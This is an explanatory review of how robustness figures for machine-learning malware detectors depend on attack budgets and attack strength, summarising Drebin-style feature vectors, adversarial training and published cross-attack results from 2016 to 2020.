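# Attack budgets and evaluation strength in robustness claims for binary-feature malware detectors

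## What a robustness figure for a malware detector measures

A malware detector is software that classifies programs as malicious or benign. Many detectors now use machine learning. Their developers describe known malicious and benign programs by a fixed list of properties, then train a model to separate the two groups. A malware author who knows or guesses which properties matter to the model can add harmless ones, such as a permission the program never uses, until the model classifies the file as benign. Researchers call this an evasion attack, and they call a detector robust to the extent that it still flags the altered program.

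Papers usually report robustness as a percentage, most often the share of malware samples that the detector still catches after an attacker modifies them. That percentage depends on how many properties the attacker may change and on how thoroughly the researchers searched for changes that evade detection. Two papers can therefore correctly report very different figures for the same detector.

### From a program to a list of zeros and ones

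Much of the Android work builds on the feature scheme in *Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014). Without running the app, the detector reads its compiled code and its manifest, a file in which every Android app declares its components and the permissions it wants. From the manifest it collects requested hardware and permissions, component names, and the system messages the app listens for. From the code it collects calls to permission-protected functions, the permissions those calls actually use, calls to functions common in malware, and network addresses. Across roughly 129,000 apps, this produced about 545,000 distinct strings.

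Each string becomes one position in a binary feature vector. The position holds 1 if the app contains the string and 0 if it does not, so an app that asks to send text messages has a 1 at `SEND_SMS`. The vector does not record how often or where a string occurs. Almost all of its values are zero. Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, counted 48 features in the average app of the Drebin collection and 62 in the average malicious one. More than half of the 545,000 positions are network addresses, most of which occur in only one app each. Later researchers often trim the list. Li, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *PAD*, kept only the 10,000 most frequent features.

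*Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes Windows programs only by which Windows API functions they use. These are the named functions through which programs request services from Windows. The paper's corpus of some 54,700 files contained 22,761 such functions, so each program becomes a vector of 22,761 bits. Each bit records whether the file uses one particular function.

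The model then uses the vector to classify the app. Drebin's model is linear, so it adds up the learned weights of the features that are present and flags the app if the sum exceeds a threshold. Most later detectors are neural networks, in which the effect of one feature depends on which others are present.

### The vectors an attacker can reach

Evaluations usually let the attacker turn 0s into 1s but not 1s into 0s. The reason, as Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) explain in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, is that adding a permission leaves an app's behaviour unchanged, while deleting a permission or function call that the malicious code needs can break it. However, they also simulated a stronger attacker who removes features from the code, and some of the attacks that Li and colleagues use allow removals too. Adding features to a real program can also change other features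 that the attacker did not choose, which Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) call side-effect features in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*.

Under the addition-only rule, the vectors an attacker can reach from a program x with m possible features are

S(x) = { x′ in {0,1}ᵐ : x′ⱼ ≥ xⱼ for every feature j }

In words, every 1 in x stays a 1 and every 0 may go either way. If x contains n features, S(x) has 2 to the power m − n members, counting x itself. A budget k shrinks the set to those vectors that differ from x in at most k places:

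Sₖ(x) = { x′ in S(x) : x′ has at most k more 1s than x }

The attack's task is to find a member of Sₖ(x) that the detector classifies as benign. With an unlimited budget, Sₖ(x) is simply S(x).

Take an invented linear detector with five features and a threshold of 1, so that it flags any program whose score is above 1.

| Feature | Present in x? | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to send text messages | 1 | +3 |
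| Call that reads the device's ID | 1 | +2 |
| Requests the camera | 0 | −1 |
| Reads the calendar | 0 | −2 |
| Sets the wallpaper | 0 | −2.5 |

The program x = (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) scores 5, and the detector flags it. Three positions are free, so S(x) has 2³ = 8 members. With k = 1 the attacker can reach scores of 4, 3 or 2.5, all above the threshold. With k = 2 the attacker can also add two features. Camera and calendar give 2, camera and wallpaper give 1.5, and calendar and wallpaper give 0.5, which counts as benign. The smallest evasive change is therefore two features, so the detector is robust on this sample at k = 1 but not at k = 2.

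For a linear detector, adding the absent features with negative weights, most negative first, gives the lowest possible score at every budget, so no search is needed. This doesn't work for a neural network, because the effect of one feature can depend on the others. The camera feature, for example, might lower the score on its own but raise it when the wallpaper feature is present. Trying every member of Sₖ(x) would find the lowest score, but there are too many combinations unless the budget is small or the feature list is short. Researchers therefore use attacks that search only part of the set.

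### Attack success rate, robust accuracy and the curve

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, define the attack success rate at k as the share of attacks that evade the detector while changing at most k features. Robust accuracy is the complement, the share of attacked malware that the detector still catches. Suppose an attack on 100 malware samples produces these results, again invented:

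| Budget k | Attack success rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 90% |
| 10 | 25% | 75% |
| 25 | 50% | 50% |
| 50 | 70% | 30% |
| Unlimited | 90% | 10% |

An abstract could truthfully describe this detector as 90% robust or 10% robust, depending on the attack budget it reports. A rival with 60% robust accuracy at k = 10 looks six times as robust as this detector does in the last row, but this detector does better at k = 10. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a guide written mainly with image classifiers in mind, therefore recommends plotting attack success against the whole range of budgets.

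The curve also serves as a check on the attack. Every vector within reach at k = 10 is also within reach at k = 11, so if the success rate falls as the budget grows, the attack is faulty. Carlini and colleagues add that an attack without limits should reach 100%, since it can turn any image into a picture of something else. This second check is less reliable for addition-only attacks on malware, because the original 1s stay in place and the model may classify every member of S(x) as malware. In the extreme case, a detector's weights are all zero or positive, so added features can never lower its score and its curve stays flat. Such detectors exist, though Li and colleagues note that they tend to lose a good deal of ordinary accuracy.

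Many papers summarise the curve by the median number of changes. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi compute it over successful attacks only, which is reasonable when nearly all attacks succeed but misleading when most fail. For example, if an attack evades detection on one sample in ten, with four changes each time, the median is 4 even though the detector withstood the attack on 90% of the malware. Counting each failed attack as needing infinitely many changes avoids this problem, and the median is then the budget at which the curve crosses 50%.

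The denominator also matters, though less. Grosse and colleagues count only malware that the detector caught before the attack, while Al-Dujaili and colleagues also count malware that it had already missed. If a detector catches 92 of 100 samples and an attack flips 46 of those, the evasion rate is 50% under the first convention and 54% under the second.

Robustness figures of this kind do not include benign programs. A detector that flags every program has 100% robust accuracy but is useless, which is why Carlini and colleagues also ask for accuracy on unattacked data.

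### Why a measured figure is an upper bound

For the five-feature program at k = 2, an attack might add absent features in the order of the table, camera first and calendar second. It would reach a score of 2, run out of budget and report failure. An evaluation that used this attack would list the sample as robust, although adding calendar and wallpaper evades detection. A failed attack shows only that its search did not find an evasive vector, whereas a successful attack proves that one exists by producing it.

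The same asymmetry holds for the whole test set. The true robust accuracy at k is the share of malware samples x for which Sₖ(x) contains no evasive vector. An attack can succeed only on the remaining samples and may miss some of them, so the measured robust accuracy is at least as high as the true one, and a better attack can only bring it closer to the true value.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, contrast robustness measured with an attack with ordinary test accuracy. Accuracy on held-out samples can be too high or too low, and a larger sample shrinks the error. A weak attack always makes the detector look more robust than it is, and testing more malware samples does not correct this. They call the error "obscurity" and define it as the true worst-case loss minus the loss that a given attack causes. When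 they re-tested five published defences for image classifiers with stronger attacks, four fell from reported accuracies between 15% and 75% to below 10%. The fifth, an adversarially trained network, held at a little under 47%.

Running several attacks tightens the bound if researchers count a sample as evading whenever any of the attacks succeeds on it. Suppose one attack evades on 40 of 100 samples and another evades on a different 40. A table with one row per attack shows 40% twice, and a reader who takes the worst row concludes that the detector catches 60%, but an attacker who can try both methods evades on 80 samples. *New CleverHans Feature* (Goodfellow, 2018), a report on a software library for such tests, describes the worst case, in which each of n attacks succeeds on a different n-th of the data, so every row shows 1/n while the combined success rate is 100%. Even the combined rate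 is only a lower bound on the true evasion rate.

Researchers can also test the attack itself. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes altering a defence so that it is vulnerable by construction, then running the original evaluation on the altered version. If the attack finds no evasive input in the altered version, its failure against the real defence is only weak evidence that the defence is robust.

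### Adversarial training as a two-player problem

The most common way to raise these figures is adversarial training, in which developers train the detector on malware that an attack has already modified. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that malware researchers later adopted. Write θ for the model's adjustable parameters, y for the correct label, and L(θ, x, y) for the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. Ordinary training picks the θ that minimises the average loss. Adversarial training solves

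min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the reachable vector on which the current model does worst. In the outer minimization, the defender adjusts θ to lower the loss on the vectors the attacker found. Al-Dujaili and colleagues apply the inner step only to malware, reasoning that developers of benign software do not want it flagged. Their training loop draws a small batch of programs, about half of them malicious, replaces each malicious vector with an attacked version computed against the current model, updates the parameters once on the mixed batch, and repeats.

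If the inner search were exact, a low value of the whole expression would guarantee that no allowed change fools the model on most of the data. In practice, a training attack with a limited number of steps approximates the maximum, so the training loss, like any measured robustness figure, covers only the vectors that its attack finds. Carlini and colleagues therefore warn against measuring robustness with the training attack alone. The model may have learned to defeat that attack without removing the evasive vectors, so an evaluation also has to search for vectors that the training attack misses.

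### Features changed, iterations and step size

Three numbers in these papers are easy to confuse, partly because authors use the letter k for two of them. The budget is the number of features that differ between the original vector and the final one. The iteration count is the number of times the attack consults the model and updates its candidate. The step size is how far a candidate value moves in one update.

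Al-Dujaili and colleagues write "k = 50" for their fast gradient attack, where 50 is the number of iterations. The attack has no cap on the number of added features, which could run into the thousands. It treats each binary feature as a number that can take any value between 0 and 1. At each iteration, it computes the gradient of the loss and moves every feature by 0.02 in the direction that raises the loss. A feature that starts at 0 and always moves upwards therefore reaches 1 after 50 iterations. The attack then rounds every feature to 0 or 1 and restores any original 1 that was lost.

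If the same attack ran for only 20 iterations, no feature that started at 0 would rise above 0.4. With a rounding threshold of 0.5, all of these features would return to 0, so the attack would output the original malware unchanged and the evaluation would record perfect robustness. Randomised rounding instead turns a value of 0.02 into a 1 with a probability of 2%, so if 5,000 features rise to 0.02 in the first iteration, about 100 of them are switched on.

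Other attacks add one feature per iteration, so a limit on iterations also limits the number of features added. Grosse and colleagues use such an attack, which adds the feature with the largest gradient towards "benign" at each iteration. Bit coordinate ascent, one of the four attacks in Al-Dujaili and colleagues, works in the same way, so its 50 iterations allow at most 50 additions. The two meanings of k therefore appear in the same results table.

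Li and colleagues plot detector accuracy against iterations from 0 to 100. A reader could easily mistake this for a budget curve, with the number of features changed on the horizontal axis. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi instead give each gradient attack 10,000 iterations, then count how many features each successful vector changed and plot success against that count.

The budget represents a real constraint on the attacker, such as the risk that heavy modification breaks the program or draws attention. A cap on iterations reflects only how much computing the evaluators chose to use, and Carlini and colleagues point out that hardly any plausible attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000. Their test for whether the search ran long enough is to double the iterations at a fixed budget. If the attack's success rate rises, the earlier robustness figure was too high.

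## 2016 to 2018: From a small cap on added features to unlimited addition

In 2016 Grosse and colleagues trained 35 neural networks on the Drebin apps and attacked each with a budget of 20 added features. In 2018 Al-Dujaili and colleagues trained detectors against attacks that could add any number of features. The two papers therefore measure resistance to very different attackers. The 2018 results also vary widely with the attack used for testing.

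### The 2016 attack and its cap

The attack from Grosse and colleagues adds features to an app's vector one at a time. For each feature the app lacks, it computes the partial derivative of the network's "benign" probability, which estimates how much that probability would rise if the feature were present. It adds the feature with the largest positive derivative, recomputes the derivatives for the new vector, and repeats until the network classifies the app as benign, the budget runs out, or no remaining feature has a positive derivative.

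The derivative only estimates the effect of adding a feature, because it describes a tiny change, while the attack changes the feature from 0 to 1. The attack also never removes a feature it has added, so a poor early choice permanently uses up part of the budget. An attack that could swap one addition for another might evade the same network with fewer additions.

The researchers let the attack add only manifest features, about 234,000 of the 545,333 in the collection. Adding one takes a single extra line in the manifest and doesn't interfere with the app's code. They left out function calls and network addresses because adding those to the code takes more care. This makes their attacker weaker than a real one willing to edit code.

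They justify the limit of 20 by the size of ordinary apps. The malicious apps in the collection have 62 features on average, and the middle half have between 35 and 83. Twenty additions bring the average malicious app to 82, still inside that range. The argument works only with the malware figures, though. Across the whole collection, which is about 96% benign, the middle half of apps have between 23 and 61 features, so the average malicious app is just outside the range before the attack adds anything.

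The cap roughly limits how unusual the altered app may look. It has little to do with keeping the app working, since a twenty-first unused permission is as harmless as the twentieth. A detector that sees only the feature vector also has no rule against apps with many features, and one benign app in the collection has 9,661.

### What twenty additions achieved

Within this budget, between 35% and 84% of the malware that the networks had caught evaded detection after the attack. The paper's text puts the low end at 50%, but its results table lists three networks below that. The networks' average number of added features ranged from 10.5 to 17.8 out of a possible 20. The network with the lowest evasion rate also had the highest average, which suggests that the cap stopped many of the attacks on it before they could succeed. With a budget of 40, much more of its malware might have evaded detection.

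None of these 35 networks had a defence. They differed in the number and size of their layers and in the share of malware in each training batch. Grosse and colleagues found no rule linking the layers to resistance. The attack got 70%, 56% and 84% of malware past a network with two layers of ten neurons when malware made up 30%, 40% and 50% of its training batches, respectively. Because undefended networks vary this much, a ten-point gain is hard to attribute to a defence unless researchers repeat the training several times.

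The evasion rate for the main design, two layers of 200 neurons each, was between 63% and 69% at malware shares of 20% to 50%. The abstract of the conference version, *Adversarial Examples for Malware Detection* (2017), gives 63%.

The preprint also tests several defences on the main design. Training the detector on fewer features mostly made it easier to evade, and the evasion rate reached 99% in the worst case, when the detector used only manifest features. Grosse and colleagues attribute this to the larger influence of each remaining feature. The attacker could also add any feature that the manifest-only detector used. Distillation, in which a second network learns from the output probabilities of the first, lowered the evasion rate to 38.5% in the best case, but the distilled detector missed considerably more unmodified malware.

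For adversarial training, they attacked a finished network, used 20, 100 or 250 of the resulting vectors as extra malware, and trained the network for one more round. At a malware share of 30%, 100 extra vectors lowered the evasion rate from 73% to 67%, and 250 raised it to 79%. But the paper's main table lists 63% for an undefended network with the same layers and malware share. The ten-point difference between the two baselines is larger than the six-point gain from the defence, so these experiments can't show whether adversarial training helps.

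### A curve in place of a cap

Demontis and colleagues, who worked on Drebin's linear detector in 2017, had a more practical reason to limit the attacker. Every change to code that the app actually runs risks breaking the app, and a heavily altered program may show traces of tampering. They plotted the detection rate against the number of changed features rather than choosing a single limit. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of benign apps, which makes the curves comparable.

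Their defence rests on a simple bound. If an attacker changes K features of an app, a linear detector's score f can fall by at most the sum of its K largest weights w in absolute value:

f(x) − f(x′) ≤ |w₍₁₎| + … + |w₍K₎| ≤ K · max |wⱼ|

A detector whose largest weight is small therefore forces the attacker to make many changes. Demontis and colleagues trained such a detector, which they call Sec-SVM, by keeping every weight between fixed lower and upper limits during otherwise ordinary training. The largest weight was about 2.5 in the ordinary detector and 0.5 in Sec-SVM. If an app scores 5 points above the threshold, an attacker needs at least two changes to evade the ordinary detector and at least ten to evade Sec-SVM.

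The measured curves agree with the bound. When the attacker knew all the weights, the ordinary detector's detection rate fell to 60% after two changes, and Sec-SVM's fell to the same level after fifteen. The paper calls this a gain of about ten times, although the ratio is 7.5. A single measurement at 20 changes would have put both detectors at or below 60% without showing how much sooner the ordinary one reached that level. These curves are trustworthy because the best attack on a linear model requires no search.

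They also drew curves for attackers with less knowledge. One attacker trains a substitute detector on other apps and attacks that. Another knows only how often each feature occurs in malware and in benign apps, and first changes the features that best distinguish the two. This second attacker reduced detection less with the same number of changes. But with enough changes, its malware vectors became almost identical to benign ones, and no learning method could then separate the two groups.

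The kind of change an attacker can make matters as well as the number of changes. When Demontis and colleagues tuned Sec-SVM, features typical of malware got larger weights than features typical of benign apps. The attack on Sec-SVM therefore mostly removed features, which an addition-only attacker can't do.

*Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (Melis, Scalas and colleagues, 2020), a later study by largely the same group, allowed only additions. Evading Sec-SVM took 31 added features for an app from the FakeInstaller malware family and 39 for one from the Plankton family. An evaluation with the 2016 budget of 20 would have counted both apps as robust.

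Curves make it hard to choose between two detectors, so both studies also average over budgets to get a single number. Demontis and colleagues used such an average to pick the weight limits for Sec-SVM. They scored each setting by its detection rate without an attack plus 0.01 times its mean detection rate over every budget from 1 to a maximum M. The average depends on M. A detector that catches everything up to 25 changes and nothing beyond 30 has a perfect average if M is 25 and a poor one if M is 200.

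### Four attacks without a budget

Al-Dujaili and colleagues treated every vector in S(x) as a working version of the malware and set no cap on additions, so an attack could switch on more than 20,000 of their 22,761 functions. They trained one network normally and five adversarially, and tested all six on 3,800 malicious and 3,800 benign programs. Four of the training attacks were new, and the fifth was the 2016 attack by Grosse and colleagues.

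The deterministic fast gradient sign method (dFGSM), described in the first section, moves all features at once in steps of 0.02 and rounds at the end, so it can add thousands of features. The published experiments ran it for 50 iterations. The released code, ALFA-group's *robust-adv-malware-detection* (2018), defaults to 25, which raises a feature from 0 only to about the rounding threshold of 0.5.

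The randomised version, rFGSM, takes the same steps but ends with randomised rounding, so two runs on the same program may produce different vectors. It can also add thousands of features.

Multi-step bit gradient ascent, BGA, works with 0s and 1s throughout. In each iteration it flips every feature whose derivative, taken in the direction of the flip, is at least

‖∇L‖₂ / √m

The threshold is the root mean square of all m derivatives, so the attack flips features whose derivatives are larger than typical, and it can flip many in a single iteration. It keeps the vector with the highest loss from all the iterations.

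Multi-step bit coordinate ascent (BCA) flips only the feature with the largest derivative in each iteration. All four new attacks restore any original feature they switched off, and return the unmodified malware if they find no version with a higher loss.

With 50 iterations, BCA and the 2016 attack can add at most 50 features, while the other three attacks have no cap. The paper doesn't report how many features any of the attacks changed, so its results can't be placed exactly on a curve like the one for Sec-SVM.

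### The cross-attack table

Al-Dujaili and colleagues attacked each of the six networks with each of the five attacks. In this table, each row is a network, named after the attack used in training, and each column is an attack used in the test. Each cell gives the percentage of malicious test programs that the network classified as benign.

| Trained against | No attack | dFGSM | rFGSM | BGA | BCA | 2016 attack |
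|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.1 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 41.7 | 99.7 |
| dFGSM | 6.4 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 27.4 | 99.2 |
| rFGSM | 5.7 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 35.0 |
| BGA | 7.6 | 39.6 | 17.8 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 68.4 |
| BCA | 7.6 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 91.8 | 7.9 | 98.6 |
| 2016 attack | 14.0 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 37.5 | 14.1 | 15.6 |

The "No attack" column gives the percentage of unmodified malware that each network missed, which is 8.1% for the ordinary network. The rates in the other columns include these programs. Among the malware that the rFGSM-trained network caught before modification, the 2016 attack's evasion rate is (35.0 − 5.7) / (100 − 5.7), or 31%.

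The ordinary network detects only 0.3% of the malware, about eleven of 3,800 programs, under four of the five attacks. Under the fifth, BCA, it detects 41.7%.

Each adversarially trained network withstands its own training attack, with evasion rates of 6.4% for dFGSM, 5.9% for rFGSM, 7.6% for BGA, 7.9% for BCA and 15.6% for the 2016 attack. The attacks added between 0 and 1.6 percentage points to the share of malware that the networks already missed. Testing each network only against its own training attack would therefore have suggested five successful defences. The code released by ALFA-group uses the same number of iterations in training and testing, so these tests repeat the training attack unchanged.

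In the other cells of the dFGSM row, random rounding raises the evasion rate from 6.4% to 21.1%, BCA to 27.4%, and the 2016 attack to 99.2%. The network is therefore less robust than the 6.4% rate suggests, and dFGSM is a poor test of it. Since dFGSM has no cap, it could have reached every evasive vector that the 2016 attack found, but it failed to find them. A likely cause is that dFGSM changes many features together, so the network learned to recognise heavily padded malware but learned little about malware with a few well-chosen additions.

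The network trained against BCA does even worse. BCA evades it only 7.9% of the time, but the other four attacks evade it between 91.8% and 99.5% of the time, about as often as they evade the undefended network.

Training against BGA gives middling robustness. BGA gains nothing over no attack and BCA evades detection 10.9% of the time, but dFGSM succeeds 39.6% of the time and the 2016 attack 68.4%. Random rounding is less effective than fixed rounding here, at 17.8% against 39.6%, the reverse of the result for dFGSM training. The network trained against the 2016 attack also misses most malware modified by dFGSM or rFGSM, which it wasn't trained on. Both evade it 69.3% of the time, while BGA reaches 37.5% and BCA gains 0.1 points over no attack.

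The rFGSM-trained network is the best of the six. The four new attacks each succeed against it at most 7.0% of the time, so Al-Dujaili and colleagues could have reported at least 93% robust accuracy if they had tested only with their own methods. The 2016 attack lowers this to 65%, which is still only an upper bound. This 28-point drop from a single attack outside the family gave good reason to try others, and later researchers did.

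Part of the rFGSM network's advantage comes from flagging more programs overall. It flagged 11.8% of the 3,800 benign test programs, against 8.2% for the ordinary network, or about 137 more false alarms. The network trained against the 2016 attack flagged fewer programs, with 4.3% false alarms and 14.0% missed malware. Al-Dujaili and colleagues suggest that adversarial versions of malware can come to resemble benign programs, so a network that learns to flag them also flags some benign ones. Demontis and colleagues compared detectors at a fixed false-alarm rate, but this table does not, so some of the difference between its rows may reflect where each network draws the line between the two classes.

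### Why BCA did so badly against the ordinary network

BCA and the 2016 attack both follow a gradient and add one feature per iteration, but BCA gets 41.7% of the malware past the ordinary network, while the 2016 attack gets 99.7% past it. Al-Dujaili and colleagues point to the attacks' different objectives. BCA increases the loss, while the 2016 attack increases the network's benign output and ignores the malicious one.

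With two classes, however, that difference should disappear. Write F₀ for the benign probability and F₁ for the malicious one. They sum to 1, and the loss on a malware sample is L = −log F₁, so

∂L/∂xⱼ = (1/F₁) · ∂F₀/∂xⱼ

Because the factor 1/F₁ is positive and the same for every feature, the feature that raises the loss fastest also raises the benign probability fastest. If both attacks chose only among absent features, they would add the same features in the same order. The attacks' aims could differ only if the 2018 implementation of the 2016 attack used the network's raw outputs, before their conversion to probabilities, because the raw benign output can rise without the malicious one falling.

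The printed formula for BCA suggests another explanation. In each iteration it picks the feature with the largest value of

(1 − 2xⱼ) · ∂L/∂xⱼ

The first factor is +1 for an absent feature and −1 for a present one, so the formula ranks removals alongside additions, including removals of the original malware's features. If the top-ranked change is the removal of an original feature, BCA switches that feature off, and the next part of the formula switches it back on because the malware needs it. This leaves the vector and its gradient unchanged, so the attack keeps picking the same feature until its iterations run out.

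The invented five-feature detector from the first section shows the effect. It flags programs that score above 1, and the malware in the example scores 5.

| Feature | Present? | Weight | Drop in score if flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to send text messages | 1 | +3 | 3 |
| Call that reads the device's ID | 1 | +2 | 2 |
| Requests the camera | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Reads the calendar | 0 | −2 | 2 |
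| Sets the wallpaper | 0 | −2.5 | 2.5 |

BCA as printed picks the text-message permission, since removing it would lower the score the most. It removes the permission and then restores it, so after 50 iterations the vector is unchanged and the evaluation records the sample as robust. The 2016 attack considers only absent features. It adds the wallpaper feature, then the calendar feature, and reaches a score of 0.5, which the detector classifies as benign.

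Three other results fit this explanation. BGA uses the same factor and the same restoring step, in both the formula and the ALFA-group code, but it reaches 99.7% because it flips many features per iteration, so a wasted flip on an original feature doesn't block the useful ones. The BCA-trained network is nearly as easy to evade as the ordinarily trained one, which would be expected if its training attack often returned the original malware. BCA training also produced no more distinct malware vectors than ordinary training did, according to the paper's count.

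This explanation is an inference from the printed formula. The released BCA function might contain a check that the formula omits, in which case something else must account for the gap. Someone could settle this by running the function on the ordinary network and counting the programs whose vectors stop changing before the network misclassifies them. If the count is high, every figure in the BCA column is too low, including the 6.8% for the rFGSM-trained network.

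### The blind spots covering number

The count of distinct vectors comes from a measure that Al-Dujaili and colleagues proposed as a running indicator of robustness during training. They call the regions where a detector has seen no examples its blind spots, and reason that a network that has trained on more versions of each malware sample should have fewer of them. For an attack A, the blind spots covering number is the average over the malware samples x of

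(versions of x that A produced in training) / (number of vectors in S(x))

For a program that uses 100 of the 22,761 functions, the denominator has about 6,800 digits, so the exact ratio is effectively zero. The paper therefore reports a substitute. It counts the distinct malware vectors that appeared during training and divides by the count for ordinary training. The counting uses a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that records whether an item has come up before. The result is 1.0 by definition for the ordinary network and 4.0 for the rFGSM-trained network.

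Al-Dujaili and colleagues observe that higher values go with lower evasion rates. This holds for the average over the five attacks, but it breaks down for the most successful attack on each network:

| Trained against | Covering number | Average evasion rate | Highest evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| rFGSM | 4.0 | 12.1% | 35.0% |
| BGA | 3.5 | 28.9% | 68.4% |
| dFGSM | 2.6 | 32.3% | 99.2% |
| 2016 attack | 1.6 | 41.2% | 69.3% |
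| BCA | 1.0 | 79.5% | 99.5% |
| Nothing | 1.0 | 88.1% | 99.7% |

The dFGSM-trained network saw more distinct vectors than the network trained against the 2016 attack, but its worst result is 30 points higher. An attacker who can choose the method will pick the one that works, so the last column is relevant to robustness and the average isn't. Six networks would also be weak evidence for a correlation.

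A more basic problem is that the measure counts vectors regardless of their effect on the network. A version of the malware with one irrelevant function added counts as much as a version that the network classifies as benign. Training ran for 150 passes over the data, so a developer who added a few random functions to each malicious program in each pass could push the covering number to nearly 150 without training the network on any hard cases. Al-Dujaili and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that the count ignores where the new vectors lie in relation to benign programs.

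The count may also be wrong. The code from ALFA-group converts each vector to text before recording it. NumPy, the software library that holds the vectors, by default writes out only the first three and last three entries of an array with more than 1,000 entries. Under that default, the filter would treat all vectors with the same six end values as one, so the total could never exceed 2⁶ = 64, however many versions the attacks produced. This is unconfirmed for the published runs, since another part of the program could change the setting. But 4.0 is surprisingly low for rFGSM, which rounds at random and attacks a network that changes throughout training. Over 150 passes it should have produced far more than four versions of each program, unless it mostly failed and returned the original.

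## 2019 to 2020: Combined, gradient-free and discrete-search attacks

In the 2018 experiments, one attack from outside the family used in training cut the rFGSM-trained network's robust accuracy from 93% to 65%. Over the next two years, researchers tested detectors against a dozen or more attacks at a time, then began combining attacks into one.

### Twelve attacks and four defences

Podschwadt and Takabi (2019), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, ran twelve attacks on networks of a single design because earlier papers had used different data and models. They used two sets of Android apps, Drebin and APDS. They reduced Drebin to the 500 features that a statistical test ranked highest. APDS describes 398 apps, half of them malicious, by 330 permissions.

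Of the twelve attacks, one is the 2016 attack by Grosse and colleagues and four are from Al-Dujaili and colleagues. Six others add features typical of benign apps, remove features typical of malware, or alternate between the two. The twelfth, MalGAN, trains a neural network to produce additions that get past a stand-in detector. Podschwadt and Takabi limited the 2016 attack to 25 changes, while MalGAN had no limit and added an average of 164 of the 330 APDS features.

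Without a defence, the most successful attack evaded the Drebin network 33% of the time, and seven attacks evaded the APDS network every time. Podschwadt and Takabi suggest that the Drebin network's shorter feature list gave the attacks fewer features to change. Grosse and colleagues had mostly found the opposite, so the result may depend on which features remain.

They then tested four defences. The table gives the percentage of malware that each network classified as benign under some of the attacks. Its undefended column matches the APDS results, so the comparison appears to use only that set.

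| Attack | Undefended | Distillation | Random feature nullification | Adversarial training | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 | 12.0 | 85.6 | 2.7 | 8.7 |
| dFGSM | 100 | 100 | 13.7 | 7.8 | 100 |
| BGA | 11.7 | 100 | 72.5 | 3.9 | 100 |
| 2016 attack | 100 | 100 | 100 | 27.5 | 100 |
| MalGAN | 77.1 | 95.8 | 100 | 62.5 | 12.5 |
| Removal only | 100 | 100 | 96.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Alternating removal and addition | 100 | 100 | 100 | 25.5 | 100 |

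Distillation and the ensemble of three networks gave almost no protection against the stronger attacks. Random feature nullification, which switches off a random set of features before each classification, resisted dFGSM but missed 86% of unmodified malware. Adversarial training, which used dFGSM, was the only defense that helped against most of the attacks.

Even that network misclassified 62.5% of the malware modified by MalGAN, which only adds features, and all of the malware under the removal-only attack. Podschwadt and Takabi exclude removals from their threat model because hiding a feature takes an attacker much more effort than adding one. The test set is also small, at a quarter of 398 apps. About 50 of those are malicious, so one malicious app changes a malware detection rate by about two percentage points.

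The attacks in the battery are also less varied than their number suggests. Podschwadt and Takabi note that one of the six addition and removal attacks follows the same strategy as the 2016 attack, and the two have identical results. Carlini and colleagues warn that running many nearly identical attacks adds little to an evaluation.

### Mixtures of attacks

A table like this one shows results for an attacker who uses one method on every sample. *Adversarial Deep Ensemble* (Li and Li, 2020) lets the attacker choose separately for each sample. Its "max" attack runs every available method on a malware vector, under every available set of allowed changes, and keeps the result with the highest loss. In a two-class detector, a malware vector classified as benign always has a higher loss than one classified as malware, so the "max" attack evades on a sample whenever any component attack does.

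Li and Li adapted the idea from *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019), which studied image classifiers. Tramèr and Boneh measured a classifier's error against an adversary who picks the worst type of distortion for each image. They consider this a more natural security measure than average error over distortion types.

After each round, the iterated "max" attack runs all the methods again from the winning vector, so one method can continue from a vector on which another got stuck. Li and Li allowed five rounds and stopped earlier if the loss no longer changed. The procedure is greedy because each round keeps only the best vector and discards weaker ones that might have led further.

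Their mixtures combine four versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), which, like dFGSM, follows the gradient through fractional feature values and rounds at the end. *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware* (2020) explains that when a network is very confident, its derivatives are close to zero and plain gradient steps barely move the vector, so each version rescales the gradient differently. PGD-ℓ1 changes only the feature with the largest derivative. PGD-ℓ2 moves all features in proportion to their derivatives, and PGD-ℓ∞ moves them all by the same amount. PGD-Adam takes its step sizes from Adam, a standard algorithm for training neural networks.

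### Attacks without gradients

Li and Li also used attacks that need only the detector's verdicts. A mimicry attack changes a malware vector to resemble a benign app. Demontis and colleagues had earlier imitated benign apps as a group, using the frequency of each feature, whereas Li and Li imitated individual apps. Their Mimicry×30 makes 30 versions of each malware vector, each guided by a different benign app, and keeps the evasive version with the fewest changes. The 30 is a measure of search effort, unrelated to the budget.

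Li and Li took two more attacks from Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), who used them on images of handwritten digits in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*. The salt-and-pepper attack sets randomly chosen features to 0 or 1, within the allowed changes, and raises the share of altered features in small steps until the detector classifies the vector as benign. It then repeats the search to look for a smaller share that also works. Li and Li used 1,000 steps and ten repetitions.

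The pointwise attack starts from a modified vector that evades detection and reduces the number of changed features. It goes through those features in random order, restores each to its original value, and keeps the restoration if the vector still evades detection. It repeats this until restoring any one of the remaining changed features would cause the vector to be detected.

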